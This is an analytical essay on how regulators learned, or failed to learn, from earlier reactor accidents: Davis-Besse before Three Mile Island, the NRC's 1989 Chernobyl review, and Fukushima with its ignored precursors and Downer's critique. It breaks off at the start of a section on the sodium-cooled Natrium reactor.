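The closest comparison is with the RBMKs still running in Russia, at Smolensk, Kursk and Leningrad. The 1992 account blamed the reactor's design as well as the crew, so the safety of these reactors can be judged by checking each part of the design, not only by how careful their present operators are. Soviet authorities told INSAG that new rods left no water column at the bottom of the core, that full insertion took 12 seconds instead of 18, and that 24 additional rods could act within 2.5 seconds. Dyatlov gives the void effect after the changes as +0.8β, down from about +5β. On these figures, the mechanism of the 1986 accident is much weaker, though the void effect is still positive. According to the design documents, the space around the core can now withstand nine fuel tubes bursting at once, but Steinberg says that nobody has verified this by experiment.

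## What American regulators took from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad, because the ministry in charge had not told them. A few years after that accident, a similar warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in the United States, although nobody was keeping it secret.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

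On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, was running at 9.5% of full power when a false signal interrupted the water supply to a steam generator. Steam generators remove heat from the reactor's closed water circuit. Without that cooling, the water grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve. According to a report filed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, the valve received nine signals to open or close within 40 seconds and then stuck open. A later study of accident precursors for the NRC attributed the failure to a missing relay in the valve's control circuit. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another report in the NRC's files.

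The falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which replace lost water. The operators soon stopped them because the reactor appeared to have too much water already. A reactor of this type has a tank called the pressurizer, in which a cushion of steam above the water keeps the circuit under pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the circuit held, and they were trained never to let it fill completely. But the relief valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As steam escaped there, the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the bubbles pushed more water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. After about 20 minutes the operators realised what was happening and closed a second valve in the same pipe, and the fuel survived.

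On 28 March 1979, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor running at nearly full power. A pump supplying the steam generators failed, and the relief valve opened and did not close. It discharged coolant for more than two hours, according to the *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers. The control-room instruments led the operators to believe that the valve was shut and too much water was entering the reactor, so they did not replace the lost coolant. About half the core melted. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost nearly a billion dollars.

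Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had seen the danger before the Three Mile Island accident. On 1 November 1977, Joe Kelly wrote a memo suggesting that the company tell its customers about Davis-Besse. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). It described a "serious concern" that operators might stop the pumps too early, and said operators must keep the pumps at full flow until they could make up for all the heat the reactor was producing.

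Kelly and Dunn worked in engineering, but another department, Nuclear Services, wrote the procedures and trained the operators. *A Little Background*, a blog account Devanney wrote decades later, describes a turf war between the two departments. By his account, a member of Nuclear Services told Kelly that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. Devanney openly sides with the engineers, but Babcock & Wilcox had certainly sent its customers no new instruction by March 1979. The NRC had also been informed. An August 1979 letter to the head of the presidential inquiry, in the files of the NRC (1979), lists the report on the stuck valve that Davis-Besse's owner had submitted after the event.

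This lesson would have been easy to apply to Three Mile Island. The two reactors had the same maker, and every step that mattered at Davis-Besse could happen there too, including the operators' response. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, attributes that response to training. The main difference was that Davis-Besse had been at a tenth of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown. That should have increased concern about other plants. But the engineers' opponents seem to have judged the event by its outcome, and so did not regard it as an accident that anyone needed to learn from. They did not argue that other plants were different.

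### The changes after 1979

The NRC's response to Three Mile Island applied to plants from every manufacturer. It required utilities to keep an engineer on site who could reach the control room within ten minutes, and it expanded operators' training in heat transfer and fluid flow. It also ordered new emergency procedures. The old ones were written for particular accidents, so operators who mistook one accident for another would follow the wrong steps, as they had at Three Mile Island. The new "symptom-based" procedures start from what the instruments show, such as falling pressure, whatever the cause.

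Other rules dealt with what happens once the fuel is damaged. At Three Mile Island, the hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which can explode. From 1981 the NRC required plants with the smallest containments to fill them with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn. It later required some larger types to have igniters or similar equipment to deal with the hydrogen produced if 75% of that metal reacted. The agency also had utilities and local authorities spend heavily on emergency plans for the surrounding population.

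Putting all this into practice took more than a decade. NRC's *Summary of Chernobyl Followup Research Activities* (1992) reports that inspections of the new emergency procedures at 30 sites in 1988 found many plants had not fully carried out their programmes. Inspections up to 1991 found some improvement, but the same kinds of problem remained.

### Comparing Chernobyl with American plants

Chernobyl was much harder to compare with American plants, since its design, manufacturer and regulator were all foreign. The NRC's staff published their comparison in April 1989. NRC's *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation*, also known as NUREG-1251, covers six areas:

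- administrative controls and operating practices
- design
- containment
- emergency planning
- severe-accident phenomena (how a ruined core behaves and what it releases)
- graphite-moderated reactors

Within each area, the staff chose issues linked to something that had caused the accident or made it worse. For each issue, they described the American rules, listed work already under way and judged whether more was needed. This approach is close to Bartha's test, because the staff started from an explanation of the accident and asked which parts of it applied elsewhere.

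Chernobyl Unit 4 had a positive void coefficient, meaning that its reactivity rose as cooling water turned to steam. Soviet scientists had estimated that turning all the water to steam would add 2.5 percentage points of reactivity, about four times the delayed-neutron share of 0.65%. In American reactors, water is also the moderator, so losing it normally reduces reactivity.

The staff examined one exception, which occurs in pressurized-water reactors, the most common American type. Operators of these reactors dissolve boron in the water to absorb neutrons. When the water expands or boils, some of the boron leaves the core with it. Early in a fuel cycle, when the water contains a lot of boron, this can make the coefficient slightly positive. The staff estimated that this effect could add at most about 0.5 points of reactivity, less than the delayed-neutron share. They concluded that a Chernobyl-type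 surge could not begin "from normal conditions", meaning operation within the limits of the plant's licence.

Outside those limits the margin is smaller. If operators wrongly started a pressurized-water reactor while it was cold, the water could add about 2 points, and the staff called this the closest approach to a direct analogy with Chernobyl. They still expected a different outcome, because the water would not be about to boil and nearly all the rods would be out of the core and ready to drop. A full scram takes about 2 seconds in these reactors and 4 in boiling-water reactors, compared with the 15 seconds the staff gave for Chernobyl.

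The staff also looked for power surges that could happen without a positive void coefficient. For example, if a pipe broke and the emergency pumps injected water without boron, reactivity could rise by up to 10 points. Weekly checks of the boron in the emergency tank make this unlikely. The staff sent a dozen such sequences for further study.

**Accidents at low power.** Chernobyl exploded at about 7% of full power, although engineers generally regarded low power as safer than high power. American rules required designers to consider every operating state, but the analyses often treated full power as the worst case, and the regulator's staff found gaps. Licences let owners take more safety equipment out of service when a reactor is shut down, and the containment may be open. In one permitted state, a single leak could have disabled both pumps that remove heat from a shut-down reactor. The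 staff did not expect such gaps to be a serious threat, because operators would have much more time to respond than at full power, but they recommended a systematic study.

The staff believed the Chernobyl operators had deliberately disabled several safety systems that could have prevented the accident. American operators also bypass safety systems, for maintenance or to shut a reactor down smoothly, but the control room must continuously display each bypass, and many circuits make it impossible to bypass two duplicate systems at once. The staff admitted that a determined operator could still pull fuses or close a valve by hand. They judged this very unlikely because several people in the control room would have to agree to break the rules. They recommended only that existing work on bypasses continue.

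Chernobyl's Unit 4 had no containment that could hold in the material from a ruined core, whereas American plants had substantial ones. Research suggested that these could withstand 2.5 to 3 times their design pressure. But the design pressure was based on a broken pipe rather than a melted core, and the NRC staff reported a perception that General Electric's boiling-water containments would probably not survive a core melt. Few individual plants had had a detailed assessment. Sweden, France and Germany were meanwhile adopting filtered vents, which relieve the pressure while trapping most of the long-lived radioactive material. The staff recommended no new programme, because plant-by-plant studies were about to begin and the United States was already examining vents. The NRC reconsidered venting after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

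Overall, the staff concluded that the rules needed no immediate changes, because American designs had "largely anticipated and accommodated" the causes of the accident. But they wanted to re-examine operator training, emergency planning and containment performance, and to extend research on reactivity surges, low-power accidents and the release of radioactive material. Much of this work had begun before Chernobyl, often because of Three Mile Island.

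### Fort St. Vrain: the same graphite, different feedback

Fort St. Vrain in Colorado was the only commercial American reactor with a graphite moderator, so on the surface it seemed the most worrying. The staff found two features it shared with Chernobyl: the graphite, and control rods that fall into the core by gravity. But graphite contributed to the power surge at Chernobyl only in combination with cooling water, whose loss raised power.

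Fort St. Vrain used graphite, as Chernobyl did, but was cooled with helium. Helium has almost no effect on neutrons, so losing it would not have caused the kind of surge that drove the Chernobyl explosion. Reactivity also fell as the core heated up. If the control rods failed, operators could shut the reactor down by releasing boron carbide pellets from hoppers above the core.

The graphite did matter for other kinds of accident. About a tenth of Chernobyl's graphite burned, so the staff asked Fort St. Vrain's owner to consider a fire fed by air entering the reactor vessel if it failed at the top and bottom at once. The staff thought this extremely improbable and agreed that flooding the building could put the fire out. The graphite supports could also break, letting the core drop away from the control rods hanging above it, which would raise reactivity. The staff considered a limited risk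 study and new experiments on graphite under thermal stress, but Fort St. Vrain closed in 1989 and the NRC dropped both.

The comparison with Chernobyl was more relevant to another American graphite reactor, the N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State. It made plutonium and electricity and, like Chernobyl, was cooled by water. That design made the void coefficient the obvious thing to check, though it did not prove that the coefficient was positive, as Chernobyl's was, because its size and sign depend on the proportions of fuel, water and graphite. The NRC's review did not cover the N Reactor because it belonged to the Department of Energy, which carried out its own assessment.

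### What the follow-up found

The NRC limited its follow-up programme to issues with a "direct, clear, and substantial" relationship to the events at Chernobyl, while allowing for reasonable extrapolation between the designs. Of the programme's 23 tasks, the staff started three because of Chernobyl and a fourth partly because of it. The other 19 were adjustments to existing work. Most of the work would have gone ahead without the accident, so it is hard to say how much Chernobyl changed American regulation.

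One of the three new tasks concerned violations of procedures. In 1989 the staff had written that operators would not wilfully violate the limits in their licences, but had admitted that a study could support this belief more firmly. Researchers then screened more than 1,200 incident reports from January 1984 to July 1988 and found 707 cases of someone not following a procedure. Only 10 were clearly wilful and 579 were clearly inadvertent. The NRC had not established whether the other 118 were wilful.

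These numbers only partly support the staff's belief. The sample left out many reports and any violation that went unnoticed or unreported, and there was no count of how often workers had followed procedures correctly. The more useful finding was that inadvertent violations mostly came from faults in the procedures, which were inaccurate, ambiguous or not detailed enough. None of the 707 had harmed the public, but plants with more violations tended to do somewhat worse on other measures of safety. The NRC responded by broadening a project on how to review and improve procedures.

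The study of low power and shutdown had more important results, partly because of an event in Georgia. On 20 March 1990, the first reactor at the Vogtle plant was already shut down, with less water than usual in its cooling circuit, when an accident in the switchyard cut off its outside electricity. One emergency diesel generator was out of service for maintenance, and the other failed. The reactor had no cooling for 36 minutes.

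Estimates of the risk of an accident during shutdown varied widely. A study of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire put the core damage frequency during shutdown at about a sixth of the figure for full power. In France, one study attributed almost a third of a reactor's total core-melt frequency to periods when it was not producing power, and another, of a larger design, attributed 55%. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about operators' mistakes, but even the lowest was too high to ignore. Most earlier risk studies had counted only accidents that began at full power.

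In a February 1992 draft report, the NRC's staff concluded that plants had protected the public adequately during shutdown, but that substantial improvements seemed warranted. They blamed the weaknesses mainly on the "false premise" that a reactor is safe because it is shut down. They suggested planning shutdowns better and changing training, instruments, fire protection and operating limits.

Low power was dangerous at Chernobyl because it made the chain reaction unstable. At Vogtle the chain reaction had already stopped, and the danger was that heat from the fuel would boil off the water. Chernobyl gave American regulators a reason to check a state that engineers had assumed was safe, but the dangers they found had different mechanisms from Chernobyl's. Brookhaven National Laboratory also studied surges in reactivity at American plants and found that few of the possible sequences were likely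 enough to need further analysis.

Chernobyl also drew attention to the risks of testing. The explosion had happened during a test of safety equipment, so the NRC staff asked whether any of the tests the agency required did more harm than good. They found that some tests had shut reactors down unexpectedly and that others wore out emergency generators. At some older plants, a fault in one diesel generator could require the owner to test the others every eight hours. The staff recommended reducing 33 of the 46 requirements they examined for pressurized-water reactors and 20 of the 31 for boiling-water reactors. A similar review would probably have happened without Chernobyl, but this one shows that a lesson from an accident can be a reason to relax a safety rule.

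### Which verdicts survive the later account

The 1989 review's method could not correct errors in its sources. The staff took their facts about Chernobyl from the Soviet report of August 1986 and from INSAG-1, which blamed the operators for much that INSAG-7 later attributed to the design. American agencies and industry bodies had compiled these facts in an earlier report for the NRC, and the Department of Energy had not checked its chapter in that report, on the reactor's design, with the Soviet designers.

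The conclusion about the void coefficient still holds, because the later account made Chernobyl's void coefficient no less important and the figure of 2.5 points roughly agrees with INSAG-7's. The reactors differ in their physics regardless of who was to blame.

The staff's treatment of the control rods was less accurate. Their final text of 1989 left open whether the scram had added reactivity, although Soviet experts had acknowledged two years earlier that it had. Some American analysts thought so too, but calculations at Brookhaven showed no significant contribution. The staff had also compared the rods with those in American reactors and found nothing in the American designs that could produce a comparable effect. Because they had checked a suspected cause without waiting for proof, their conclusion still held when the suspicion turned out to be right.

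The section on bypassing safety systems is the weakest. INSAG-7 showed that station rules had permitted operators to disconnect the emergency cooling and required them to block one of the automatic scrams, so American safeguards against disobedient operators would have prevented neither. The staff should have asked here whether the approved rules themselves allow a dangerous state. They did ask this in a neighbouring section on the availability of safety equipment, and the gaps they found during shutdown were among the most useful results of the review.

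The NRC staff also had thin support for their conclusion that unacceptable attitudes among operators were not a serious concern. The NRC did not evaluate attitudes directly, but inferred them from training, regulations and inspections. The staff pointed out that the Chernobyl test would have broken several federal regulations. But a regulation can prevent an accident only if someone enforces it, and INSAG-7 reports that the RBMK's design had itself broken Soviet safety rules and nobody had stopped it.

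INSAG-7 added that designers who learn of a fault must tell the people who run the reactors, a lesson the 1989 review could hardly have included. American regulators could have learned this from their own history, since Dunn's warning had not reached Three Mile Island. After that accident the NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience, and the 1989 review cites one of its studies. But none of the review's six areas covers whether news of a fault would now travel from one American plant to another.

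Outside criticism did not change the NRC's main conclusions. The agency published a draft of *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* in September 1987 and printed the public's comments, with the staff's replies, in the second volume of the final version (1989). The staff corrected some facts and modified some lesser assessments. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, also petitioned the NRC for new rules about graphite fires in research reactors and at Fort St. Vrain. The NRC denied the petition in 1987, relying on existing emergency plans and safety information. A review by Brookhaven found no evidence from Chernobyl, or from the 1957 Windscale reactor fire in Britain, that burning graphite was a credible risk in the American reactors it considered.

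### "Could not occur in the United States"

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, states in its fact sheet *Chernobyl Accident and Its Consequences* that an accident like Chernobyl "could not occur in the United States". The fact sheet gives several good reasons, including the positive void coefficient and control rod design of Chernobyl's RBMK reactors. But it also wrongly calls these reactors "pressurized water reactors", the most common American type, which somewhat undermines the contrast.

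The NRC has sometimes sounded similar. In 1992 its staff wrote that an accident identical to Chernobyl could not happen in the United States because reactor designs differed. But they wrote this to introduce a study of procedure violations, which they had begun because they feared that violations could cause some other serious event. In 1989 the staff limited their claim to a particular kind of power surge in reactors operating within their licences, and described a large accident of any kind as unlikely but not impossible.

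The industry's statement is well supported for the water-moderated reactors that the NRC licenses if "like" refers to the mechanism of the accident. If it refers to a large release of radioactive material, the differences in void coefficient and control rods do not establish the statement, because a core can also melt after a successful shutdown, as it did at Three Mile Island. The fact sheet's other arguments, such as the rule that American operators must alert local authorities within 15 minutes, concern how well people could protect themselves after a release. In their chapter on emergency planning, the NRC's staff wrote that releases from American plants could be as severe as Chernobyl's, although they expected many accidents to release considerably less.

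## Fukushima: earlier floods and accidents that were judged not to apply

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan and the tsunami that followed killed nearly 20,000 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Daiichi* (2013). Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down correctly but then melted down because their owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not remove the heat that the fuel was still producing. More than 110,000 people left their homes, according to the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

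### How three cores melted

Fukushima Daiichi had six boiling-water reactors of a General Electric design. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the earthquake struck, and the other three were shut down for inspection. Control rods entered the running cores and stopped the chain reaction within seconds. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started, as designed.

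About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 15 metres high reached Units 1 to 4, which stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that used seawater to carry heat away. It also flooded the basements that held most of the generators and the switchgear, the panels that route electricity to pumps and instruments. Two air-cooled generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear was under water. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which cut off most of the readings in the control room.

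Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump, but its valves closed when the power failed, and the staff did not realise for hours that it had stopped. Its fuel began to melt that evening. Steam-driven pumps cooled Unit 3 for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for nearly three days before those cores melted too. As at Three Mile Island, the overheated cores produced hydrogen. The containments were full of nitrogen to prevent an explosion, but the hydrogen leaked into the buildings around them. Unit 1's building exploded on 12 March and Unit 3's on 14 March. Unit 4's core contained no fuel, but hydrogen from Unit 3 reached its building through shared pipes, and the building exploded on 15 March.

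Units 5 and 6 survived because they stood three metres higher and because one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, with its switchgear intact. Operators used the generator to power cooling for both reactors.

This mechanism requires an event that cuts off the grid and disables the backup power at the same time, and an outage that outlasts the batteries and steam-driven pumps. A river flood or a large fire could cause this as well as a tsunami. When one event disables several safeguards that engineers had counted as separate, they call it a common-cause failure.

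### Three earlier events

Critics called TEPCO's first full report on the accident, in June 2012, self-justifying. The company then set up a task force, which criticized the company much more harshly. In the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the task force named three foreign events that could have led TEPCO to reduce the damage.

The first was at Le Blayais, on an estuary in south-west France. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the plant's flood walls and into three buildings. The walls allowed for the highest tide but not for waves on top of it. The storm also cut some of the outside power, though the emergency generators kept working. Le Blayais showed that one flood could disable equipment in several buildings while outside power was also disrupted. TEPCO looked into why the walls had failed, confirmed that Japanese designs already assumed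 the worst conceivable tsunamis and high tides, and stopped there without examining what would happen at its own plants if that assumption was wrong.

In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost outside power, and then its emergency generators failed to start. Two Japanese regulators told TEPCO to check whether this could happen at its plants. The company answered that a similar accident was very unlikely "because inspections and maintenance are appropriately performed", and the regulators accepted this. This was a clear case of what Cook and Woods call distancing through differencing. Good maintenance makes a generator more likely to start, but not if it is flooded.

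The tsunami of December 2004 flooded the seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. This showed that a tsunami could stop a plant from releasing reactor heat into the sea, even when it did little other damage. TEPCO did not formally evaluate the event, because the rest of the plant was undamaged and the event was rated zero on the international scale of nuclear incidents. The company did begin a long-term review of whether its own pumps and motors were watertight.

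TEPCO's reviewers had studied the causes of these events and ignored the effects. An Atlantic storm and a faulty power line in Taiwan have little in common with a Pacific tsunami as causes, but they threatened the same equipment. Toft and Reynolds call this kind of likeness event isomorphism. TEPCO also admitted to motives unrelated to engineering. Its staff feared extra cost and work, and worried that acknowledging a danger might help people who were suing to close the plant.

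Japanese regulators did take some notice of Madras. In 2006 they studied flooding together with the utilities, and TEPCO examined what a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level would do to Fukushima Daiichi. According to NAIIC (2012), the independent commission that Japan's parliament appointed, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that such a wave could cut off all the plant's electricity. After that, the only open question was whether a wave could get that high, since nobody needed an analogy with France or India to show what flooding could do to the plant.

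### TEPCO's own estimates

When TEPCO applied to build the plant in 1966, it designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. By 2009, after adopting newer methods, it had raised its official estimate to 6.1 metres.

In 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. The Association for the Study of Failure, a Japanese group that analyses accidents, gives the panel's estimate as a 20% chance within 30 years of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake somewhere along the trench. In March 2008 TEPCO used that forecast to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Its managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the forecast further, and built no new defences in the meantime. Okuyama's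 *TEPCO and its governance* (2026), drawing on evidence from the later criminal investigation and trials, describes this as management putting off tsunami measures.

TEPCO had some grounds for doubting the 2002 forecast. The seismologists interviewed for *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the government investigators' final report of July 2012, had disagreed about it and had generally not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the area. A government disaster council had left the forecast out of its planning because the kind of earthquake it described had never happened off Fukushima. Japanese courts later acquitted TEPCO's former executives of criminal negligence.

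These doubts were about how likely the wave was, not what it would do if it came, and watertight doors or a few batteries upstairs would have cost far less than a sea wall. TEPCO had also made a trial calculation that a tsunami had about a one in 10,000 chance each year of exceeding the height the plant was designed for, and concluded that the risk was not high. That conclusion might be reasonable if a slightly higher wave did only slightly more damage. At Fukushima Daiichi, any wave that topped the 10-metre-high ground threatened all the power supplies at once, so the company needed to know how often that would happen and what would still work afterwards.

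On 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked the ministry responsible for the earthquake panel to soften a draft passage about a great tsunami in 869, because the wording suggested that such earthquakes had happened often. After the disaster, the panel rewrote its text and gave the average interval between these earthquakes as about 600 years.

### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, owned by another utility, Tohoku Electric, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a wave of about 13 metres reached it. All three of its reactors shut down safely, and several hundred local people who had lost their homes took shelter on the site.

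Tohoku Electric's first estimate of the largest likely tsunami, made around 1970, was also about 3 metres, but the company built on ground 14.8 metres above the sea. Yanosuke Hirai, a retired executive on its planning committee, had insisted on a high site, with the tsunami of 869 in mind. TEPCO had started with a bluff more than 30 metres high and cut it down to 10, partly to reach firm rock and partly to make seawater easier to pump.

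Onagawa was lucky as well. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the tsunami's peak. One of its five outside power lines survived. Seawater still got into a basement at Unit 2 and disabled the cooling for two of that reactor's three emergency generators. If the site had been lower and had lost all its outside power, Onagawa might have had much the same accident as Fukushima Daiichi.

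A popular explanation of Fukushima blames Japanese culture. In NAIIC's English summary, the chairman called it a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to national habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. But the height of the ground explains most of why one plant flooded and the other did not. National culture may have made the accident more likely, but it cannot explain that difference, because Tohoku Electric's engineers grew up in the same country and answered to the same regulator.

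### How Japan had read Chernobyl

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government on reactor safety, investigated Chernobyl and reported in 1987 that Japan's rules needed no urgent change. It relied largely on the differences between the Soviet RBMK and Japan's water-moderated reactors. This reasoning was sound for the explosion, because the differences affected the mechanism that caused it. Fukushima's reactors did not undergo a runaway rise in power in 2011.

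But Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had also shown that a core could be destroyed and that a country should plan for it. Japan partly accepted this lesson. In 1992 the commission encouraged utilities to prepare for severe accidents, though it called such accidents practically inconceivable from an engineering point of view. Preparation was voluntary, and TEPCO and the other utilities strongly opposed making it compulsory. TEPCO finished its measures in 2002 and did little more after that.

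Those measures dealt only with internal events, such as a burst pipe or a generator that fails by itself. The government committee noted in its interim report of December 2011 that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were both accidents of this kind, each involving a single reactor. One of TEPCO's improvements let a reactor without power draw electricity from its neighbour. This helps if one reactor's generator breaks down, but much less if the sea floods the generators at both. Japan had learned from the earlier accidents, but its measures still assumed that only one reactor would fail, a feature of those accidents that was not essential to the danger.

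Experts pointed out the gap several times. In 2007 a Japanese panel reviewed a draft IAEA guide to severe accidents and noted that it covered earthquakes and floods, which Japan's measures did not. Japan sent the IAEA comments on the draft but did not mention the difference. In 2008 outside experts reviewing a new reactor at Tomari, in Hokkaido, recommended including external events, but the discussion group met only once.

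*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* quotes explanations that officials later gave, which were mostly about Japan. Atsuyuki Suzuki, a former chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, spoke of a "typically Japanese reality" in which local sentiment came first. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed the nuclear regulator, said it was hard to tell people living near a plant about a remaining risk after assuring them that the plant was safe. Both may have described the politics accurately, but neither gave a reason to think that a Japanese core would stay cool without power.

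TEPCO took a similar attitude to terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool even if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. The details were secret at first, and TEPCO's staff missed the hints in later American publications. They also believed that terrorism would not happen in Japan. In March 2011 Fukushima's workers had to improvise in the dark, injecting water with fire engines and running gauges off spare batteries. TEPCO found these measures "very similar" to what the American order required, which American plants had already prepared.

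So the reasons for setting Chernobyl aside were partly about its mechanism, and those justified ignoring the void coefficient. But people also used reasons about Japan to justify ignoring much more, with much less evidence.

### Disowning Fukushima

After 2011, foreign experts explained why Fukushima did not apply to their own countries' reactors. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), the sociologist John Downer argues that such explanations follow every nuclear accident and protect the credibility of official risk estimates. Before 2011, a commonly quoted estimate was one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years. If experts treat each accident as an exception, no accident counts against that estimate. Downer suggests that the public keeps trusting the experts even though accidents keep happening.

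Downer identifies four defences, including what he calls the interpretive defence, in which experts deny that the assessment failed. The American Nuclear Society suggested in 2011 that Fukushima could be considered a "success" because the disaster was larger than anything the designers had planned for. Downer replies that choosing what to plan for is part of assessing the risk, so underestimating a tsunami is an error in the assessment. His reply seems right, and TEPCO's history supports it.

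The relevance defence is that Fukushima does not apply elsewhere because other reactors, or other countries' regulators, are different. Downer answers that American engineers designed Fukushima's reactors and that 23 reactors in the United States were of the same type. Regulators in several countries had approved the design, and Japan had a first-class reputation for engineering until the accident.

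According to the compliance defence, the estimates would have been sound if people had obeyed the rules. But people everywhere break rules, and no rulebook covers every situation, so an estimate that assumes perfect obedience is wrong. Finally, in the redemption defence, experts admit the mistake and say they have fixed it. Downer agrees that assessments improve after accidents, but says nobody can know how many errors remain. One of his examples of a possible surprise other than a tsunami is the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which stands downstream of a large dam. The lead author of an NRC report on flooding said that the plant would almost certainly melt down if the dam failed.

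Downer does not claim that these defences are always false. He grants that failure is ambiguous and that assessment practices do differ. His evidence, mostly public statements and press coverage, shows that people routinely use the defences. It cannot show which uses are wrong, because an honest engineer and an evasive one may both say that their reactor is different.

The best reply to Downer is that some differences between reactors are physical and outsiders can check them, such as whether a reactor gains reactivity when it loses its cooling water (a positive void coefficient). Western experts called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident", and Downer treats the phrase as an evasion. It was an evasion as a claim about the whole industry, but the narrower claim about the void coefficient was true, and Fukushima did not refute it.

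This distinction also applies to one of Downer's own examples. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that the RBMK's design made a meltdown like Three Mile Island's "practically impossible". Downer says that Chernobyl soon disproved this. Strictly speaking it did not, because the two accidents had different mechanisms. Still, readers could mistake the claim for an assurance that the RBMK was safe, when it addressed only one way of destroying a core.

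The same approach works for Fukushima. In February 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, where a shut-down reactor had lost all its power in 1990. Downer notes that the agency's chairman voted against the licences because they did not require the owner to make changes arising from Fukushima. But the new reactors use gravity and natural circulation to cool the core for three days without generators or operators. Engineers can test the valves, calculate the heat flow and check what a flood would do to the water tanks. If the results confirm that the cooling works, this difference directly affects the mechanism of the 2011 accident. The claim that operators are better trained is hard to test, and better training would not have stopped the flood from reaching the switchgear.

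This reply does not refute Downer's main argument. Checking a design against known accident mechanisms cannot reveal unknown ones, so it cannot support a figure like one accident in 100,000 years. It can show that a particular accident does not apply to the design, but not that no serious accident will happen.

### The American response

The NRC had concluded after Chernobyl that its rules needed no immediate changes. Within weeks of Fukushima, it set up a task force, which reported in July 2011. The task force considered a similar sequence of events unlikely in the United States and saw no need to shut plants down. But it found that the rules for accidents beyond what plants were designed to withstand had become a patchwork, and it made twelve main recommendations.

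In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders:

- **Backup equipment.** Every plant had to be able to keep its fuel cool after losing its normal power and its access to cooling water, at all its reactors at once. Owners were to rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere.
- **Vents.** Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's, or the closely related next model, needed reliable vents to relieve the pressure. Workers at Fukushima had struggled to open theirs without electricity or compressed air. In 2013 the NRC strengthened this order so that the vents would also work after a core had melted.
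- **Fuel-pool instruments.** All plants needed dependable gauges for the water level in the pools that hold used fuel. During the accident the NRC's chairman had told Congress that Unit 4's pool was dry. It was not, but nobody had a reading that could settle the matter.

The first order was based on a loss of power, whatever the cause, so the owner of a plant in Illinois could not avoid it by showing that no tsunami would reach the plant. TEPCO's reviewers had failed to consider the loss of power separately from its cause when they looked at Le Blayais and Maanshan.

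American regulators would have found Fukushima hard to dismiss. Bevelacqua (2013), in *Nuclear Regulation in the United States and a Possible Framework*, recalls that after the Chernobyl accident the NRC stressed the differences in reactor design and Chernobyl's lack of a containment. Neither argument applied to Fukushima, whose reactors used water as the moderator and had containments of an American design. The reactors shut down properly, but heat from the fuel then destroyed them, and every power reactor produces such heat after shutdown. American rules on blackouts also generally assumed that power would return within hours, but Fukushima's did not return for more than a week.

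The United States also had a precursor. In 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, a plant with the same type of containment as Fukushima's Units 1 to 5. The fire burned for about seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety systems. Bevelacqua notes that it drew attention to common-cause failures long before 2011. In June 2011, while the task force was still working, floodwater from the Missouri River surrounded the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. The reactor was already shut down and stayed safe. The NRC had found the plant's flood preparations inadequate the year before and had made the owner improve them.

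Sites still differed, mainly in the floods and earthquakes each could expect. The NRC told every owner to recalculate these hazards with current methods, which was a fair way to find out whether the differences were real. But in 2019 the commissioners voted three to two for a final rule that did not generally require owners to protect their portable equipment against the newly calculated hazards, and left the question to reviews of individual plants.

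## Whether Chernobyl applies to sodium-cooled reactors such as Natrium

Natrium, the reactor TerraPower is building near Kemmerer, Wyoming, uses liquid sodium as its coolant and has no moderator or water in its core. It is therefore not covered by the argument that American regulators could use to treat Chernobyl's power surge as irrelevant to most U.S. reactors. Those reactors use water as the moderator, and losing the water normally stops the chain reaction.

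### The comparison and the replies

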